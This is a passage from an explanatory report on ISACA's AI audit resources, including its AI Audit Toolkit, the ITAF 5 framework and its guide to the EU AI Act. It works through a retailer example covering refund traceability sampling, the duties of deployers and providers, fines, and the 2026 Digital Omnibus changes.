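The guide is most useful when a company builds its own model. A retailer that buys a finished chatbot may have little access to the first four stages, but it can still evaluate the product and monitor its answers.

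### Inside the AI Audit Toolkit

The AI Audit Toolkit turns this general advice into a library of controls. It consists of Excel spreadsheets with an assessment guide, and ISACA describes the controls as "derived from select control frameworks and law". For each control, the toolkit gives auditors questions to ask, an assessment method and suggested evidence.

ISACA says on its blog that the sources include two general security documents, NIST 800-53 (a US catalogue of security and privacy controls) and ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security). For AI specifically, ISACA analysed the EU AI Act, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and a list of ten machine-learning security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation.

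ISACA's Tokyo committee reports that the toolkit maps its contents to a different NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, and to the EU AI Act. ISACA is the better authority on where it got the controls, so their source is NIST 800-53. A mapping only shows which parts of another framework correspond to a control, and ISACA could have added one without using that framework as a source. The committee is probably right about the mapping because it reviewed the workbook itself. But ISACA's blog post, launch announcement and store description don't mention the AI Risk Management Framework, so a buyer who needs that mapping should confirm it before paying.

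ISACA groups the controls into families and categories. In its launch announcement, ISACA names four of the areas they cover:

- fair treatment and the reduction of bias
- privacy and people's rights over their data
- people's experience of working with AI
- security in the way staff design and build systems

The toolkit also links its controls to six dimensions of explainability from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. Explainability here includes telling people how a model calculates an answer, who is responsible for a decision and how the decision might affect them. The questions below apply the dimensions to the chatbot.

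| ICO dimension | Question about a refused refund |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the chatbot refuse it? |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and whom can the customer ask for a review? |
| Data | Which information did the chatbot use? |
| Fairness | Would it treat similar customers alike? |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable is it? |
| Impact | What does a wrong refusal do to the customer? |

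All three lines can use the toolkit. ISACA suggests that the people who run a process use the lists of evidence to improve it. Those who set policy can use the controls to design better rules, and internal auditors can use the assessment method to test both the evidence and the controls. In the retailer's case, customer service could learn from the toolkit that it should keep test records, compliance write a rule about them, and internal audit check the records.

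This makes an audit more predictable, but it also lets staff prepare the documents the auditor will request. The auditor should therefore also look at records from ordinary work, such as refund payments and complaints, since nobody created those to satisfy an audit.

### A worked audit of refund decisions

Suppose the retailer's chatbot approved 2,400 refunds between April and June. An auditor wants to know whether the company can trace each decision to its inputs. The numbers in this example are invented.

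The auditor uses DSS06.05, whose three activities are recording transactions with their source information and supporting evidence, deciding how long to keep these records, and disposing of them accordingly. COBIT suggests measuring how many incidents occur in which nobody can recover a transaction's history and what percentage of the traceable log is complete.

1. *Check the design.* The auditor reads the company's logging rule. It should require the system to save the customer's request, the order details, the refund rules in force, the amount, and the employee or automatic rule that approved payment.
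2. *Draw a sample.* The auditor selects 60 refunds at random from the payment system. Sampling from the chatbot's own log would be a mistake, because a decision missing from the log could never enter the sample.
3. *Trace each decision.* The auditor finds complete inputs for 51 refunds and incomplete or missing inputs for nine. The traceability rate is 51 ÷ 60 = 85%.

Whether 85% is good enough depends on the retailer's pass mark. The toolkit does not supply one, so the retailer has to set it, preferably before the test. Otherwise managers could see the result and then choose a mark that the chatbot meets, such as 80%.

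The sample also leaves some doubt about the other refunds. A standard 95% confidence interval for 51 out of 60 runs from about 74% to 92%, so the true rate could be above or below either pass mark. The result would be much clearer if the retailer had a pass mark of 95%, which is above the whole interval.

If the records are in a consistent format, a script could check all 2,400 refunds for missing inputs, which would eliminate sampling error. If it found complete records for 2,016 of them, the rate would be 2,016 ÷ 2,400 = 84%. The retailer would then pass if the threshold were 80% and fail if it were 90%.

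The auditor should also check what the nine failures have in common. If they all date from the week after a software update, the retailer may need to fix only one fault. If staff deleted the records under the retailer's retention policy, the chatbot may have logged everything correctly, but the policy doesn't keep them long enough for the audit. The retailer would then have to weigh its wish to delete old conversations against its need to explain refunds.

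Even a perfect traceability rate would not show that the chatbot made the right decisions. ISACA says in the 2018 paper that DSS06.05 could help ensure there is enough information to understand the reasons for every AI decision. This is too optimistic, since a log can record the model's input and decision without explaining why the model made that decision.

The auditor can learn more by comparing the 51 traceable refunds with the refund rules. Suppose 45 were correct and six were not. Nobody can judge the other nine, so the share of correct decisions in the full sample is between 45 ÷ 60 = 75% and 54 ÷ 60 = 90%. A board that read "85%" as the chatbot's accuracy would be wrong, because 85% is the share of refunds that could be traced.

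### What auditors made of the guidance

The Tokyo committee reviewed the toolkit in August 2025 and praised its specific evidence and assessment methods, its mappings to other frameworks, and its grouping of questions by stage in an AI system's life. It also found ideas in the toolkit for checking AI from the viewpoints of both the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it.

But the committee warned that there are so many items that choosing the relevant ones takes considerable time. It also found some questions too abstract and noted the lack of pass or fail criteria.

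The committee's most serious complaint was that the toolkit assumes a company develops and manages the whole AI system itself. This makes it hard to use when AI is only one part of a product and comes from an outside supplier through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The retailer might be unable to answer any questions about training data because its supplier keeps that information private. ISACA itself has said that companies prefer to outsource AI, so the toolkit may suit many of the organisations that need it poorly.

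The retailer could divide the toolkit's questions into those it can test, those the supplier must answer and those nobody will answer. It could then ask for test reports in the contract and tell the board about the remaining gaps. The committee concluded that organisations should make their own checklist, selecting items that suit their use of AI and setting their own criteria. It saw the toolkit as good source material for this.

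ISACA's Luxembourg chapter produced a separate toolkit. Hartoutsios (2024), head of task for IT audit at the European Court of Auditors, described version 1.0 in a presentation there, *AI risks and audit*. The toolkit covers 36 risks in 14 categories, with 41 control objectives and 133 control activities. Hartoutsios presented it as a framework customised for AI, unlike general IT frameworks such as COBIT, and did not link it to the international AI Audit Toolkit. He also listed ISACA's AI resources and COBIT among possible criteria for the Court's IT audits.

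The chapter asks auditors to examine the model more directly than ISACA did in 2018. One of its objectives is to make a model robust, so that it performs reliably in different conditions. To check the tools used for robustness tests, auditors question the people responsible, review test plans and recent results, watch the tests, and then repeat them with other tools. Repeating a test on the chatbot might show that a spelling mistake changes its decision, which auditors would miss if they only reviewed policies.

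The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body for the UK and Ireland, reproduces ISACA's 2018 table of challenges and solutions in *Auditing artificial intelligence*, which it last reviewed in February 2024. It also recommends the same COBIT objectives and DSS06.05. The institute adds advice to discuss AI with the audit committee and suggests simple first projects, such as working with IT staff to list all AI applications and assess their risks.

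This shows that ISACA's advice has reached auditors beyond its own membership, but not that their audits improved. Old advice can also persist. The institute repeated the 2018 statement that AI had no regulations or standards, even though its page also described the proposed EU AI Act.

### The 2026 audit framework

ISACA's IT Audit Framework (ITAF) covers auditors' conduct, ethics and skills, and how they plan, perform and report their work. ISACA released the free fifth edition in February 2026, six years after the fourth. The framework has more force than ISACA's white papers because, according to ISACA's *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape*, everyone who holds its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification must follow it.

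ISACA announced that the new edition adds guidance on auditing AI and machine learning, in line with its other AI audit guidance. The edition brings AI governance into the scope of IT audit and raises expectations for transparency, ethical use of technology and oversight of automated systems. It also covers auditors' own use of AI and comes with updated sampling guidelines.

In *Why ITAF 5 Matters*, Mary Carmichael (2026), the framework's lead developer, writes that auditors once asked whether an organisation had followed the process, and must now ask whether it can stand behind the outcome. She recommends testing all transactions where possible, as the script in the refund example does. She also writes that governance still matters, because unclear accountability and poor decisions cause many technology failures.

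This brings ISACA closer to critics of purely procedural audits. It can be consistent with the 2018 advice to leave algorithms to specialists, since an auditor can check refunds against the rules without examining how the model works. But an auditor who took the old slogan to mean that outcomes were someone else's responsibility would now have to check outcomes too.

Carmichael also says the new edition helps auditors plan around cloud services, suppliers and APIs. That addresses the Tokyo committee's complaint in principle, although the retailer would still need its supplier's help to get evidence about the model.

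She also wants auditors to advise on AI adoption earlier. They could warn the retailer that a proposed chatbot keeps no logs. But if they helped choose the product or design its controls, someone else should do the later audit.

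## ISACA's guide to the EU AI Act, checked against the law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by how people use it. It bans some uses, allows "high-risk" ones only under strict conditions, and requires openness about others, such as chatbots. ISACA's *Understanding the EU AI Act* (2024) explains these rules to practitioners. ISACA revised the web version because the EU amended the act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

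The guide helps organise the work, but it is less reliable as a summary of the law, and some of its mistakes could be expensive.

### The procedure

An organisation should first find out whether the act applies to it. ISACA explains that a company outside the EU can fall under the act if it sells an AI system there or if people in the EU use the system's output. The act exempts AI for purely military purposes or scientific research.

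ISACA doesn't number its advice, but it amounts to six steps:

1. *List the AI systems* that the organisation uses or develops.
2. *Decide the organisation's role for each use.* A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A deployer uses a system professionally. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers have roles of their own.
3. *Classify the risk* using the act's categories, which may differ from the organisation's own idea of high risk.
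4. *List the duties* that come with that role and class.
5. *Check suppliers and contracts.* A contract should state whether and how the supplier uses AI, and how it will report incidents and outages.
6. *Set an escalation route,* so that staff know which problems to refer upwards and who will decide them.

ISACA adds ten general considerations, mostly adapted from *The Promise and Peril*. It also warns organisations not to write their requirements to fit the AI they already have, because an unsuitable system could then meet them.

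The second step needs care because ISACA defines "provider" too narrowly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that a company can also be a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. A company that builds a hiring tool only for its own recruiters could conclude from ISACA's definition that it is a deployer rather than a provider, and so skip most of its duties.

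In a 2026 post on ISACA's blog, cybersecurity specialist Ali Nouman warns that a company that buys an AI tool may still become a provider if it modifies the tool or puts its own brand on it. ISACA would improve the guide by adding this warning.

ISACA advises companies to consult their privacy officers early. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, already requires companies to assess risks, keep records and explain how they use people's data, so a privacy officer may have done part of the work the AI Act requires. But the AI Act also covers systems that use little personal data, such as one that controls a water supply. A privacy officer's files are also unlikely to contain a conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the act's requirements.

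### One company with three uses of AI

ISACA points out that a company can be both the deployer of a customer-service chatbot it bought and the provider of an image editor. Suppose the retailer has both systems, customers use the editor to see themselves in the retailer's clothes, and the retailer also buys a tool that screens job applicants' CVs. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

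| Use | Role | Class | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought chatbot | Deployer | Transparency rules | Customers must know they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Image editor | Provider | Transparency rules | Mark images as artificially generated or altered | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for certain systems already on the market |
| Bought CV-screening tool | Deployer | High-risk | Human oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to those affected | 2 December 2027 |

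The chatbot needs the least work. ISACA doesn't say whether the supplier or the retailer must tell customers that they are talking to AI, so the retailer should specify in the contract who displays the notice and then check that it appears.

For the CV tool, ISACA lists eight duties of a deployer. The retailer must:

- follow the supplier's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the right knowledge, training and authority
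- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system and report incidents
- keep the logs that the system generates
- carry out a data protection impact assessment if the law requires one
- tell affected workers about the system
- cooperate with the authorities

ISACA's list mentions workers, but a CV tool mainly affects applicants, so the retailer should inform them too.

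The tool's supplier has much more to do. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, pass a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. It normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities. The retailer should ask for the declaration of conformity and look for the CE marking, which indicates that the system meets the EU's requirements. ISACA warns that deployers may be liable for a provider's shortcomings.

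If a recruiter noticed that the tool was rejecting nearly everyone who had taken a career break, the retailer's escalation rule would require the recruiter to tell the head of human resources, who could suspend the tool. ISACA says that if this was an incident under the act, the retailer would have to inform the provider, then any importer or distributor, and then the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

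The retailer might also want to test whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, which would require sensitive data. Article 4a, added by the omnibus, makes an exception that allows this when other data would not be enough. The retailer would have to restrict access to the data, avoid sharing them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias. A privacy officer would be particularly useful here.

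### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. For a small or medium-sized company, it is the lower of the two. The table applies ISACA's figures to two companies.

| Breach | Limits | Large company, €1 billion turnover | Small company, €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €1.4 million |
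| Most other breaches | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €600,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €200,000 |

The large company could be fined up to €70 million for a banned practice, because 7% of its €1 billion turnover is more than €35 million. The small company could be fined up to €1.4 million, which is 7% of its turnover. If the higher limit applied to it too, it could be fined €35 million, or 175% of its annual turnover, and would probably go bankrupt. Applying the lower limit to everyone would make the fine too small for the largest companies, because one with a turnover of €100 billion could then be fined at most €35 million for breaking a ban.

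These are maximum fines, so actual fines may be lower. The omnibus also extended some of the act's support for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the usual size limit. A company of that size should check which rule on fines applies to it.

### What changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted its position, which matches the final law, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. ISACA revised its guide to reflect the omnibus, with mixed success.

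| Subject | ISACA in 2024 | ISACA's current text | The act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not on the list of bans | Banned | Banned from 2 December 2026, with detailed conditions |
| AI literacy of staff | A duty | Encouraged | Still a duty, but a lighter one |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | Timeline updated for the omnibus | From 2 December 2027 |
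| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Timeline updated for the omnibus | From 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the retailer another 16 months to prepare its CV tool. The retailer should still raise the new requirements when it next negotiates with the supplier, since a three-year contract signed now would run past the deadline. At least one compliance website still hosts the 2024 edition of ISACA's guide, so readers should check that they are not using the old dates.

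The new ban covers more than apps made for undressing people in photos, though the retailer might not realize this from ISACA's one line on it. Under the amended act, a provider can break the ban without intending such images if people could foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The clothes editor could fall under this rule, so the retailer should test whether the editor will undress someone, block requests to do so, and respond to reports of misuse. A failure could expose the retailer to the maximum fine of €70 million.

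For deployers, the ban is narrower. It applies only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

ISACA's revised advice on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, is wrong. ISACA now says that the Commission and member states "encourage" companies to ensure literacy, and adds in a note that the omnibus turned the duty into an encouraged practice. But the duty remains in Article 4, under which providers and deployers "shall take measures" to support their staff's AI literacy. They no longer have to do their best to ensure a sufficient level, and the act now specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level for an individual.

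A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means" rather than a purely voluntary model. The company must make an effort but does not have to achieve a set result.

ISACA may have mistaken a proposal for the final law. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* discusses the November 2025 proposal to replace the mandatory duty, and ISACA's new wording resembles that proposal. However, ISACA cites Parliament's June 2026 text, which contains the duty.

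The mistake already matters because the European Commission says enforcement of AI literacy began on 2 August 2026. A company that cancelled its training could be breaking the law. ISACA limits the harm by advising companies to keep training staff anyway, since people cannot oversee a high-risk system they do not understand. The retailer could train recruiters to question the CV tool's rankings, and could record who attended.

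### Three misleading simplifications

ISACA also kept three older simplifications when it revised the guide. They concern profiling, logs and the prediction of crime.

*Profiling.* Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. ISACA says that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm or does not influence decisions. This leaves out much of the rule, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. To qualify for the exemption, a system must meet at least one of four conditions:

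- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

Even then, the system is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. A program that only converts CVs to a standard format might be exempt, but not one that scores applicants on their likely performance.

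The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is, for instance, preparatory. Splitting a tool into separate modules does not help either if together they influence the decision. The retailer could easily misread ISACA here and conclude that its tool does not really influence the outcome because a recruiter makes every final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also warns employers against relying on a human in the loop to avoid the high-risk class.

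This is probably the most dangerous of the three simplifications, because it could lead a company to ignore all its duties for a high-risk system. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. Applicants could also lose the protection of oversight by trained people. The retailer should ask the supplier how it classified the tool and, if the supplier claims the exemption, ask for its written assessment. The act requires providers to document this assessment before they place the system on the market.

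ISACA says the logs of a high-risk system must include the start and end of each use, the input data, the reference database the data was checked against, and the people who verified the results. The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that this detailed list applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as one that compares faces in a crowd with a database of suspects.

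Other high-risk systems have a more general duty to automatically record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates. The CV tool may have no reference database, so the retailer could waste money asking its supplier to log one. Worse, the retailer might treat ISACA's list as complete and forget to ask for the software version and each applicant's score. Without those records, an auditor could struggle to find out why the tool began rejecting people with career breaks.

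The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* page refers to a draft international standard on logging for AI systems, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which will give more specific guidance. Until it is final, the retailer could agree with the supplier on a list of events to log and explain in writing why each one matters. Logging everything would be a poor solution because the logs would contain personal data that the retailer would have to protect.

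ISACA's list of bans includes AI that uses profiling to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The act bans such predictions when the system bases them "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. It permits AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

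ISACA's version could make companies and public bodies too cautious. Suppose the retailer's fraud model flags a refund claim because the customer returned an empty box, and an investigator then examines the evidence. The retailer might scrap the model because of ISACA's wording, although the ban probably does not cover it. A police force could make a similar mistake, though a permitted system may still be high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines discuss several such uses in law enforcement.

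### Reception of the guide

According to a post on ISACA's blog, the guide does "an excellent job" of distilling the act's main requirements in an understandable way. It is unclear whether the post's writer worked on the guide, but ISACA published both, so the praise is not independent. Outside reviews are hard to find.

The post gives sound advice on suppliers and suggests asking whether the company needs an AI product at all. But it claims that any company covered by the act must disclose its training data and carry out cumbersome risk assessments. That would be wrong for the retailer as the deployer of a chatbot, and the guide itself explains that duties depend on the company's role and the type of AI.

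The praise for the guide's clarity is fair, since a manager can follow it without legal training, but that praise is weaker evidence that the guide is accurate. The 2024 edition that the post recommended already contained the mistakes about profiling, logs and crime prediction, and ISACA did not correct them in its 2026 revision.
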